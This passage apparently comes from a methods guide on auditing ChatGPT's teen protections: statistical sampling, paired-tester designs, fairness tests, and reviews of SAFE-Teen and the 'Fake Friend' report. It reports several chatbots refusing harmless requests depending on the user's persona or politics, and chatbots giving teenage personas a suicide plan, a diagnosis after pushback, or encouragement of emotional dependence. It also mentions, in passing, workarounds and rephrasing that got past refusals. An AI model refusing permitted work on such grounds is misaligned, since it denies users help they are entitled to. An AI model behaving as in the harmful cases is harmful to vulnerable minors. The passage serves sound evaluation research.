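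The Institute received no parental alerts from "more than a dozen" new linked accounts. If there were 13, the upper limit on the share of such accounts that trigger an alert is about 21%. The Institute also reports that none of "several" accounts registered to 19-year-olds moved into teen mode. If there were five, the upper limit on the share that move is about 45%, so the result is compatible with a system that moves two in five such accounts within a week.

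Even with only five accounts, the test is good evidence against reliable detection within a week for accounts used in this way. If the system moved 90% of such accounts within seven days, the chance that it would move none of the five would be 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. The test can't show that detection never happens, and its 45% limit doesn't apply to older accounts or to teenagers who use ChatGPT differently.

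### Counting accounts instead of prompts

The Institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from the adult-registered accounts. Putting n = 1,000 into the formula would lower the upper limit from 45% to 0.3%, but this would be a serious mistake because the sorting step assigns a category to the whole account. Once an account is in the adult category, the next 200 prompts from it may add evidence to its history, but the account still provides only one observation of how the system sorts a teenager.

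The same question arises whenever observations come in groups. If N prompts come from accounts with m prompts each, and results from the same account have a correlation of ρ, the prompts carry roughly as much information about an average as this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a test sends 1,000 prompts from five accounts, 200 from each. If each account's category fully determines the result, the correlation between results from the same account (ρ) is 1 and the effective sample size is five. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 91.

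Prompts are a more sensible unit for the treatment step, where the model writes a new answer each time. If a tester wants to know how often one teen account gets a crisis hotline, 200 different prompts provide a lot of evidence. But to describe teen accounts in general, the tester needs several accounts, because memory, settings or a gradual rollout may make accounts differ.

Behera and Payal follow this rule in their simulations. They ran each simulated system 20 times in each world but counted it as one unit, because repeated runs of one system are not independent systems. Their monitor approved none of the 272 harmful systems, but they warn that this does not mean the risk is zero. The upper limit on that risk would be 1.1% if the systems were a random sample from a wider population, but they were a fixed set that the researchers had generated, so the figure doesn't apply to systems elsewhere.

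Separate accounts may not be independent either. The Institute ran all its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area. If several accounts also share a device, a tester or a script, one unusual feature may keep all of them in the adult category. In that case, 13 copies of the same persona provide much less evidence than 13 different personas, so a tester should vary topics, schedules and devices before adding more copies.

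An account also shouldn't count towards n if the event could not have happened on it. The Institute found that some of its linked accounts had not been linked for the roughly three hours that OpenAI says alerts require. If only six of 13 accounts had been linked for long enough, the upper limit on the alert rate would rise from 21% to 39%.

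## Measuring differences in treatment

Fair-housing groups and economists have spent decades developing methods to show that a landlord or an employer treats people differently because of one trait, such as race. Evaluators can use most of these methods to compare accounts. But a user-conditional policy deliberately treats some users differently, so evaluators have to test whether the differences match what the policy specifies.

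### Paired testers, matched résumés and invented accounts

In a paired housing test, two people of different races ask the same agent about the same home, and each separately records what happens. Local audits of this kind began in the 1950s, according to Cityscape's *Housing Discrimination Today* (2015). *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on more than 8,000 such tests in 28 American metropolitan areas. The researchers matched testers on gender and age and assigned each one finances that clearly qualified them for the home.

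In paired tests of rental agents, minority renters could nearly always get an appointment if the white renters they were paired with could, so a test that measured only appointments would have found almost no discrimination. But agents mentioned 11.4% fewer homes to Black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and showed them 4.2% fewer. An evaluator who checks only whether ChatGPT refuses a request could miss differences in the same way, because two accounts that both get an answer may get very different ones.

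Some differences within a pair are accidental, such as when someone else rents the apartment between the two visits. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the share of tests that favoured the minority tester from the share that favoured the white tester. They treat this net figure as a conservative estimate, since the subtraction may also remove some real favouritism towards minority testers.

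Correspondence studies use documents instead of people. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago. For most ads, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively white name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, résumé quality can't explain the gap.

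A test like this works only if the employer notices the signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not think of them as African-American names. In the housing study, agents discriminated more against testers whose ethnicity was easier to identify. Someone evaluating ChatGPT can make a similar check for age by looking at the account's Age setting.

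Remote tests are cheaper than in-person tests, but they may reach a different decision-maker. For HUD, the US housing department, researchers ran 2,009 paired tests of discrimination against gay and transgender renters, some in person and some by phone or email. HUD reports that the two methods gave similar results, but the researchers hesitated to rely on remote tests because in-person testers are sure to deal with the staff who make rental decisions. Testing a chatbot by querying its model through the developer interface is a similar shortcut. It skips the account settings, and perhaps some of the classifiers, that apply to a teenager's messages in the app.

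Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed similar tests for online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms*. In what they call a sock puppet audit, software poses as users through invented accounts. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) built such profiles for *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* and described how to verify that each one signals the intended group.

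Sandvig and colleagues point out that a housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, while an online audit usually targets one company. Bertrand and Mullainathan could average over more than a thousand employers, but someone testing ChatGPT is studying a single decision-maker whose behaviour may change with the next update.

Housing testers also distinguish research tests, which need a representative sample and a fixed protocol, from enforcement tests, which need one interaction documented well enough for a court. Similarly, one documented way around Quiet Hours would be enough for enforcement, but estimating how often ChatGPT protects teenagers requires a representative sample.

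### Hidden differences between matched pairs

Two testers can match on everything the researchers thought of and still differ in ways that an employer notices. One may interview better, or may unconsciously act out the expected result. In one prominent set of studies, the trainers had told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection in 1993, and *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains it and offers a reply. Studies that send paper applications instead of testers avoid the problem of differences in how testers behave.

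Another part of the objection applies even to paper. Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose productivity seems to exceed a threshold, c. Productivity has a visible part, x, which the researchers make equal for both applicants. It also has a hidden part, which averages zero in both groups but may vary more in one of them. If the hidden part has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a callback is:

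Φ((x − c) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let x be one unit below the threshold, and let σ be 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. White applicants then get callbacks 25% of the time and Black applicants 16%, even though the employer uses the same threshold for both groups and thinks they are equally productive on average. If stronger résumés put x one unit above the threshold, the gap reverses, with callback rates of 75% for white applicants and 84% for Black applicants. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concluded that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

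Neumark responds by varying the quality of the résumés. If the hidden part varies more in one group, a better résumé makes less difference to that group's callbacks. The effect of quality in each group therefore shows how much the hidden parts vary, provided employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suit this method. Their stronger résumés raised callback rates from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names.

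After the correction, Neumark estimated that race lowered callbacks by 5 to 9 percentage points through how employers valued applicants, compared with 3 points in the simple analysis. But the corrected estimates are much less precise, and the difference in hidden variation was not statistically significant.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten studies. The housing results were robust to it. In the labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Of these outcomes, a loss of significance is the weakest evidence against discrimination, because a correction that adds uncertainty can cause it even when the effect is real.

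The objection hardly applies to tests of ChatGPT's treatment step. An evaluator can send identical words from a teen account and an adult account with the same history, so only the category differs.

This problem matters much more for the sorting step, because age prediction presumably compares a score with a cutoff, as the employer does. Suppose scores vary more among boys' accounts than among girls'. The system will then appear to catch more boys if the test accounts have weak teenage signals, and more girls if the signals are strong. Evaluators can use Neumark's remedy by building accounts with signals of different strengths, from an occasional mention of homework to a stated age of 13.

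It is also hard to match people who differ in age. Neumark notes that employers are likely to think badly of an older applicant who has only a young applicant's work experience. Similarly, a 35-year-old's account with a 14-year-old's chat history is unusual. This mismatch is acceptable in a test of the treatment step, but it would invalidate a test of the sorting step, which uses the history to tell the two users apart.

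Written prompts can also differ in ways the evaluator didn't intend. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined a dataset of African American English tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard American English. The rewritten tweets were more formal, and in over 10% of pairs the original had more swear words. A model that responds worse to the originals may be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. An evaluator who gives the teenage persona slang and typos and the adult persona neat sentences has the same problem.

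### What equal treatment can mean

Researchers and courts use several definitions of unequal treatment, and a product can satisfy one while failing another. In the formulas below, a and b are two groups of users, x is a request, and "protected" means the reply has the safeguards the policy prescribes for teenagers.

*Disparate treatment* means handling people differently because of the group they belong to. A system avoids it if the same request has the same chance of a protected reply from either group:

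P(protected | x, a) = P(protected | x, b)

*Disparate impact* means that a rule which looks neutral affects one group more than another. To check for it, an evaluator compares overall results, using the requests that each group actually sends:

P(protected | a) = P(protected | b)

Harvey and colleagues found an effect of this kind in Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, though they measured the quality of its answers. They sent it 720 versions of shopping questions in six dialects of English. Rufus answered 6% of product questions wrongly when they included the verb "to be", but 69% when they left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" Leaving it out is standard grammar in African American English and Singaporean English, so Rufus could serve some groups worse without any information about the shopper's race. Because software produced the dialect versions, Harvey and colleagues describe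 such results as bias against text, not against people.

*Equal error rates* apply to the sorting step. The system should miss the same share of minors in each group:

P(sorted as adult | minor, a) = P(sorted as adult | minor, b)

The system should also misclassify the same share of adults in each group. Even a system with high overall accuracy can fail this test if most of its errors affect one group.

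*Counterfactual fairness* asks whether a particular person would have got the same result as a member of the other group. If D(a) is the decision for that person as a member of group a, and D(b) is the decision had they belonged to group b, the condition is:

P(D(a) = protected | this person) = P(D(b) = protected | this person)

Differences in treatment between groups are hard to measure because group membership affects other characteristics. Changing the name on a résumé alters only one signal of group membership, but a person who grew up in a different place might also have a different dialect, school and interests. The evaluator needs a causal model to decide which of these should change in the comparison.

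### When the policy requires a difference

A fairness audit usually checks that a system treats groups the same. ChatGPT for Teens would fail such an audit on age if it worked as intended, because it is meant to treat teenagers differently from adults. But nothing in the policy justifies giving a Black teenager weaker safeguards than a white one, or giving a question a riskier answer because it is in Singaporean English. The evaluator therefore needs three tests.

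The first sets a minimum level of protection, L, for covered users:

P(protected | covered user) ≥ L

Another sets a ceiling, U, on over-protection. It needs requests that the policy allows adults to have answered in full, since a refusal that the general safety rules require for everyone is not over-protection:

P(teen safeguards | uncovered user) ≤ U

For an attribute that should not matter, the evaluator uses an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the gap between two groups is smaller than some margin, δ:

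|P(protected | covered, a) − P(protected | covered, b)| < δ

The same test should be run among adults, where a gap would mean that one group gets more unwanted restrictions.

OpenAI's public promises do not include values for L, U or δ, so the evaluator has to choose them and should publish the choice before collecting data. L should vary by topic, because a detailed answer about suicide methods is much worse than a missed reminder to take a break.

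A test of equivalence between groups also needs a minimum level of protection, because a product that protects only 60% of teenagers in every dialect treats them equally but is still unsafe. Harvey and colleagues suggest that auditors apply a system's quality threshold separately to each dialect. If every group reaches a minimum of 95%, their rates can differ by at most five percentage points.

### A worked example with 200 requests

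Suppose an evaluator sends the same 200 risky requests from a teen account and an adult account, and the policy requires protected replies to at least 95% of the teenager's requests. The results are:

| | Adult account protected | Adult account not protected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen account protected | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Teen account not protected | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

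The teen account gets protected replies to 85% of the requests and the adult account to 65%, a gap of 20 points. *McNemar's test* shows whether chance could plausibly produce such a gap in paired data. It uses only the 60 pairs in which the accounts got different results. If the category made no difference, these should split about 30 to 30. The statistic is:

(50 − 10)² / (50 + 10) = 26.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so this result is very strong evidence that ChatGPT treats the two accounts differently. But the teen account got 30 unprotected replies, and the policy allows at most ten. Chance is unlikely to explain the excess, since the 95% confidence interval for the account's protection rate runs only from about 79% to 89%.

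A test for a significant difference between the two accounts does not establish whether the product conforms to its policy. If both accounts had received protected replies to all 200 requests, McNemar's test would have found no difference, even though the teen account would have met the requirement. The 20-point gap could also come from a product that protects the teenager 99% of the time or from one that does so 30% of the time.

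Equal treatment can mean that both groups get the same bad result. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of the ads, but that figure includes the 83% of all ads for which nobody got a callback. Similarly, the 20 requests in the worked example that got unprotected replies on both accounts count as equal treatment, but for the teenager all 20 are under-protection.

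On ten of the requests, only the adult account got a protected reply. Housing studies subtract equivalent cases to estimate the net effect of race, but an evaluator of conformance has to count them as failures, because the teenager received an unprotected reply regardless of what the adult received.

To show that the true rate is at least 95%, the evaluator needs more than 190 protected replies out of 200, because a product with a true rate just under 95% would often reach 190 by luck. At the usual 5% error level, the evaluator needs at least 196.

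### Showing that dialect makes no difference

Failing to find a difference doesn't show there isn't one. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to write abusive content about various groups, changing only the group named in the request. For GPT-4o, the differences between five gender groups had a p-value of 0.087, just above the 0.05 cutoff. They described this as the only combination of model and attribute without refusal bias, but a result so close to the cutoff is poor evidence of equality.

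An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 requests from a teen account in standard American English and again in African American English. In 12 pairs only the standard version gets a protected reply, and in eight only the other version does. With n pairs, b of one kind and c of the other, an approximate 90% confidence interval for the gap is:

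(b − c)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The gap is two points, and the interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7 points. McNemar's statistic is 0.8, so a fairness audit would report no significant difference. But if the equivalence margin δ is five points, the evaluator can't claim equivalence, because the interval extends past the margin.

With 2,000 requests and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 3.2 points. That is within the margin, so the evaluator can claim equivalence. McNemar's statistic rises to 8, so the gap is also statistically significant. The two findings are compatible because the dialects get slightly different treatment, but the gap is smaller than the evaluator had decided would matter.

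### Repeats, graders and many comparisons

A language model may answer the same request differently each time. Harvey and colleagues sent each question to Rufus only once because repeated queries consistently produced the same response, but an evaluator can't assume this for ChatGPT. An 85% protection rate could mean that 15% of the requests always fail, or that every request fails 15% of the time. In the second case, a teenager who asks the same thing in five new chats has a 56% chance of getting at least one unprotected reply. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by sending each request several times.

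McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so the number of accounts matters here too. With 20 pairs of accounts and ten requests from each, the evaluator can calculate the gap for each pair and analyse the 20 gaps. If the gaps average 20 points with a standard deviation of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. Bertrand and Mullainathan's result stayed significant when they similarly allowed for correlation between callbacks from the same employer or for the same first name.

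Testers also have to decide which replies count as protected. Khorramrouz and Levy used a list of common refusal phrases to classify about 72% of replies, then had each model classify its own remaining replies. Two people labelled 500 replies to check the results. The automatic labels had an F1 score of about 92.5%, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Agreement between the two people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

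That is good accuracy for comparing models, but it may not be enough to test a 95% requirement. Suppose a grader recognises 95% of protected replies and wrongly passes 10% of unprotected ones. If the product's true protection rate is 97%, the measured rate will be:

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.92

The product meets the requirement but appears to fail. The same grader would shrink the 20-point gap in the worked example to 17 points. If s is the share of protected replies that the grader recognises and f is the share of unprotected replies that it wrongly passes, the evaluator can correct the measured rate:

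true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The evaluator can estimate s and f from human labels on a random sample of replies, though people make errors too. Both figures should be estimated separately for each group, because a grader that misreads one dialect could create a false gap between groups. Graders should also not know which account a reply came from, just as housing testers shouldn't know what result to expect.

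False alarms accumulate as an evaluator makes more comparisons. An evaluator who tests ten topics in six dialects at the 5% level runs 60 tests, and should expect three significant results even if the product treats everyone alike. Harvey and colleagues used the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The evaluator ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank, i, at which the p-value is at most i/m times the chosen limit. Every result up to that rank counts as a finding.

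This correction matters when an evaluator searches many results for a failure. It is unnecessary for a claim that the product passed every test, because a bad product would have to pass, by chance, every test it should fail.

### Comparing users just under and just over 18

An evaluator can register accounts that differ only in birth date, with some users aged 17 years and 11 months and others 18 years and one month. If the policy works, replies should differ sharply between these two groups, and much less between users aged 16 and 17, who share the same teen mode. The one-month margin also allows for the week's notice that OpenAI gives before it ends teen protections.

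The comparison is even more useful with real users. Teenagers a month before and after their 18th birthday are alike in most unmeasured ways, so a sudden change in treatment at 18 is hard to explain by anything except their age category.

Software that predicts age from topics and times of use can hardly tell users who are nearly 18 from those who have just turned 18, so it will put about the same share of each group in teen mode. If it restricts 95% of the older minors, it will also restrict about 95% of the youngest adults. No cutoff can protect most of the older minors while restricting few of the youngest adults.

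An evaluator should therefore report the sorting results by year of age, because an average over all teenagers would hide differences between ages. A poor result at 17 may be unavoidable without proof of age, but a poor result at 13 is much harder to excuse.

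## Experiments that describe the user in the prompt

Accounts take time to build, so many researchers instead run paired tests that keep the request fixed and change only the description of the user. A researcher might write "I'm Maya, I'm 14 and I play the clarinet" and ask how to buy alcohol without ID, then repeat the test with the age changed to 34. The description can also go in the system prompt or an earlier turn.

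Researchers usually send these prompts through an *API*, the interface that lets developers use a model in their own software. A script can collect thousands of pairs in a day, and the researcher controls nearly all the text the model receives.

The prompt has to describe the user, because a policy for teenagers depends on who is asking. It should apply to a 14-year-old who asks about mortgages, but not to a 40-year-old who asks about teenage drinking. Khorramrouz and Levy instead changed the group that a request was about. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a related effect for harmless prompts, with Llama-3.1-8B refusing about 16% of those that referred to Jewish people.

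### Refusals after a short biography

For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, an early experiment of this kind, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. In each conversation, the user gave a short biography and then made a request that the model sometimes refused, such as to explain how people cheat on tests. Each group of users had five biographies, and the age groups were 13–17, 35–44 and 55–64.

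GPT-3.5 refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often when the prompt described the user as younger, female or Asian-American. It also tended to refuse political requests that clashed with the user's views, turning down 76% of requests for conservative positions from liberal personas and 44% from conservative ones. Support for a football team also changed the refusal rate.

GPT-3.5 gave teenage personas the fewest stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and tended to change the subject instead. An evaluator who searched only for stock phrases would have concluded that the model refused teenagers least.

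Some of the apparent age gap could come from the particular five teenagers that ChatGPT invented for the biographies. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of five biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the same ethnic group, refusals of dangerous requests differed significantly between the sets. The researchers also kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some of 22 personas but not all. This makes differences easier to find, but the refusal rates don't describe ordinary requests.

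OpenAI had not given GPT-3.5 a teen policy in these tests. The system prompt only identified the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. The age gap was therefore a side effect of training or hidden filters, and an evaluator who finds a similar gap today can't assume that a written rule caused it.

Newer studies find that the effect of a persona depends heavily on the model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that refusals of harmless tasks averaged 14.68% across models when the prompt included a persona and were much rarer without one. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), researchers asked models to complete a survey about abortion stigma in character. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 60% of personas aged 15 to 18 but only 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24, while no other model in the study refused.

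In that survey, the model played the role of a teenager instead of responding to one. Neither study repeats the 2024 age comparison on a current model, and because models vary this much, the GPT-3.5 result is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves now.

### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project of the evaluation company Vals AI and Stanford University, is the largest recent experiment on teenage users. Clinicians who treat adolescents wrote 106 scenarios on subjects such as suicide and self-harm, medical advice, and attachment to the chatbot. Each scenario specified the teenager's age and circumstances, an opening message, facts to reveal later, and what a safe response should include. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then wrote the teenager's messages in conversations of up to 20 exchanges.

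At certain points, Mock and colleagues copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply. If the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the teenager agreed in one copy and declined in the other. Other copies varied how much the teenager disclosed, or whether the teenager accepted a refusal. This turned the 106 scenarios into 983 variants. The researchers ran these on 18 chatbot APIs, with and without a "teen-aware" system prompt, and collected 32,555 conversations. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged the chatbots' replies on 22 safety criteria.

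The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria without the teen-aware prompt and 24.9% with it. The scoring was deliberately strict, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any copy of the scenario. Every chatbot did better with the prompt. Without it, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%. With it, the lowest rate was 7.5%, for Muse Spark 1.3 at its highest reasoning setting, and the highest was 43.6%, for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

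The average hides some failures that did not fall at all:

| Failure | No added prompt | Teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Forming a romantic or sexual relationship | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Not responding properly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

Even with the prompt, the chatbots also failed the criterion on physical diagnoses 66% of the time and the one on mental-health diagnoses 60% of the time.

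The improvement on emotional dependence is smaller than it looks because much of it comes from partial passes. The judge could rate a reply as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. Adding the prompt raised partial passes on this criterion from 42% to 67%, but full passes only from 4% to 18%.

When the teenager pushed back against a chatbot's limit, failures on mental-health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt and by 9.9 points with it. In one conversation with the prompt, a chatbot declined to diagnose a teenager who accepted its answer, but in a copy of the conversation where the teenager pushed back, it told them they had depression. The prompt helped more when the teenager turned down outside support. Emotional-dependence failures then rose by 17.6 points without it and by 1.6 points with it.

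The chatbots' saved reasoning partly explains this result. The judge failed 66% of replies when the reasoning did not identify the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but did not include every required step, and 14% when it included them all. Some of this difference may arise because risks that are easy to notice are also easy to handle. Still, the difference suggests that telling a model who the user is may do little unless the model also has a clear plan for responding to that user.

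The exact rates depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was also one of the chatbots tested and so graded its own conversations. Clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, but the judge's scores were compared with the clinicians' majority scores on only 58 ratings, where both thought the criterion applied to the reply. Agreement on those was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

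### Separating age from instructions

Mock and colleagues based the teen-aware prompt on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. It included both the user's age range, 13 to 17, and safety instructions. The chatbot was to encourage support from trusted people, explain that it wasn't human, avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence, refuse harmful requests, and send teenagers in immediate danger to crisis services. The 18-point drop therefore doesn't show how much a chatbot changes when it learns only that a user is a teenager. The same instructions without the age might have produced most of the improvement.

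The results fit that explanation. Emotional dependence and romance, which the prompt mentioned by name, improved most, while the chatbots kept missing indirect suicide risk. But this is only suggestive, and two more sets of conversations would settle it:

| | No safety instructions | Safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No stated age | 43.3% | not tested |
| Age stated as 13–17 | not tested | 24.9% |

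The lower-left cell would give the effect of age alone, and the upper-right cell the effect of the instructions alone.

To test a user-conditional rule, the evaluator should put the whole rule, including the condition ("if the user is under 18, do not ..."), in two prompts that differ only in the stated age. Only the teenager should then get the protections. SAFE-Teen has no adult users, so it can't show whether the chatbots would also have restricted a 35-year-old.

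The condition without a prompt also contained age signals. The simulated teenagers wrote short, casual messages, and their problems often involved school or parents. A chatbot could have guessed their age from these messages, so stating it may have added less information than it would have for a user who writes neutrally.

The two failure rates also come from slightly different sets of cases, because a criterion counts only if the conversation reaches the relevant situation. On acute harm, Mistral Large 4 failed 77 of 234 applicable ratings (33%) without the prompt and 68 of 287 (24%) with it. Much of that nine-point fall came from the larger number of applicable ratings. With 68 failures out of 234, the rate would have been 29%.

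*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of age. Its benchmark, KIDBench, covers children aged 7 to 11 and compares prompts with no sign of a child, prompts with indirect cues, and prompts with explicit instructions about age. Indirect cues improved safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and explicit instructions added another 9.9% to 30.4%. Models therefore respond to signs of a young user even without a list of safety rules. It is unclear how far this applies to 16-year-olds, whose writing is much harder to tell from an adult's.

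### Benchmarks for children and for particular users

Other child-safety benchmarks include MinorBench, with 299 test items, and SproutBench, with 1,283 items for ages 0 to 18, both listed by Mock and colleagues. Neither scores full conversations, but KORA Bench, with 781 items for ages 7 to 17, does. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed nearly half of KORA's scenarios. The apgard youth benchmark adapts KORA to mental wellbeing and, like SAFE-Teen, tests 18 models with and without a prompt about the user's age group. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether models recognise risks to children before the harm becomes explicit.

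A benchmark whose users are all children can detect under-protection but not over-protection, because a model that treated every adult as a 12-year-old could still get an excellent score.

Benchmarks of *personalised safety* include several kinds of user, so they are closer to what is needed to evaluate a user-conditional policy. In the benchmark for *PSG-Agent* (2025), the same request can be safe for one user profile and unsafe for another. *CASTLE* (2026) applies this idea to students with different cognitive and psychological vulnerabilities.

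The person or model grading the replies needs the user's profile too. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann and Raveenthiran (2025) had evaluators rate identical responses with and without information about the user's circumstances. For highly vulnerable users, that information lowered the average rating from 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). Adding realistic details about the user to the prompt did not close the gap. A tester can give graders a profile and still follow the usual advice to hide which account produced each reply, by asking them to judge every reply as if a 14-year-old had received it.

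Information about a user can also make a model less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) presents a benchmark that gives models a user persona and a memory of past chats before a harmful request. The concern is that a model will treat the request as legitimate because it fits the user's history. A single API call with a one-line user description can't reveal this problem because it contains no history.

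Experiments can also let the simulated user's behaviour reveal who they are. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with something risky. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots behaved worst with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, and concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. Psychologically healthy control users with the same six aims got significantly safer responses.

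That control group is a strength, and child-safety tests could include a similar one with adult users. But the simulated users wrote their own messages, so the vulnerable and healthy users did not send identical requests. They also had instructions to provoke a failure, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

### The missing age signal in "Fake Friend"

*Fake Friend*, an August 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, is often relevant to arguments about teen accounts because it combines account tests with API tests. The researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts to invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers had 20 prompts for each persona and talked to ChatGPT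 for up to two hours per account. Within 65 minutes, ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan for Bridget.

They then sent the same 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times each and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. In their published method, they don't report using a persona, stated age or teen-specific system prompt in these runs. One of the 60 prompts refers to a 13-year-old girl, and eight others mention school, parents or being underage. The rest, such as a request for a 500-calorie diet plan, could have come from an adult.

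The 53% figure therefore measures how a general-purpose model answered a list of risky questions, mostly with no sign that a child was asking. It is not the failure rate of teen accounts. An adult control wouldn't have helped in the API runs because the model had almost no information about the user's age.

The figure also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The API gave at least one harmful response to 36 of the 60 prompts and none to the other 24. All 638 harmful responses therefore came from the 720 attempts on those 36 prompts, a rate of 89%. The overall figure would have been much lower if the list had included more prompts like the other 24, but repeating each prompt another 20 times would hardly have changed it.

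The accounts provide better evidence about teenagers, since OpenAI had a stated age of 13 for each. They show that ChatGPT could give a self-declared 13-year-old dangerous advice in 2025, before OpenAI introduced age prediction or teen mode. But the Center did not run matching adult accounts, so the test can't show whether the stated age made a difference.

In a November 2026 follow-up, 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and simple workarounds raised this to 82%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The researchers also tested parental notifications, which requires accounts, but it is unclear from the article whether the 41% came from those accounts or from an API. Until that is known, the fall from 53% to 41% is not evidence that ChatGPT became safer for teenagers.

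### When a copy can stand in for the product

An API test is a test of a copy of the chatbot, and the copy may be a poor one. Harvey and colleagues suggest four questions for deciding whether to use one:

- Does the auditor have the resources to test the real chatbot?
- Does the auditor know which model it runs on, and can they query that model?
- Does the auditor know its system prompt?
- Does it have other guardrails, and can the auditor reproduce them?

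A small team could send ChatGPT for Teens a few hundred prompts by hand, but could not hold 32,555 conversations that way, so it may be tempted to test a copy of the product instead. The model is the easiest part to match. The Center, for instance, chose the API model closest to the one in ChatGPT. The system prompt is harder to match because many companies keep their child-specific prompts secret, as Mock and colleagues note. They had to write an approximation. Harvey and colleagues warn that an audit of a copy may not be meaningful without the real prompt.

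An evaluator can't reproduce most of the guardrails either, such as the sensitive-content setting or the parental alerts that the Youth AI Safety Institute tested on real linked accounts. A copy without these features can still be informative, but Harvey and colleagues advise against judging it on anything the missing guardrails are meant to control. Their example is Khan Academy's tutor, which uses a calculator, so an auditor should ignore arithmetic mistakes by a copy without one. Similarly, a gory reply from the API is weak evidence of what ChatGPT's sensitive-content setting would let through. SAFE-Teen's results on diagnosis transfer to ChatGPT somewhat better, as long as ChatGPT has no separate filter for diagnosis.

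Harvey and colleagues also recommend a small manual test of the real product to check that the copy behaves similarly. The Center's results allow a rough version of this check. ChatGPT gave a harmful response to 45 of the 60 prompts on the accounts, compared with 36 through the API, so the two must have differed on at least nine prompts. The Center suggests that hidden instructions in ChatGPT may have made it more compliant. However, the testers on the accounts also rephrased refused requests and followed up on ChatGPT's suggestions, which could equally explain the gap. A fair check would send each prompt as the first message of a new chat, the same number of times in ChatGPT as through the API.

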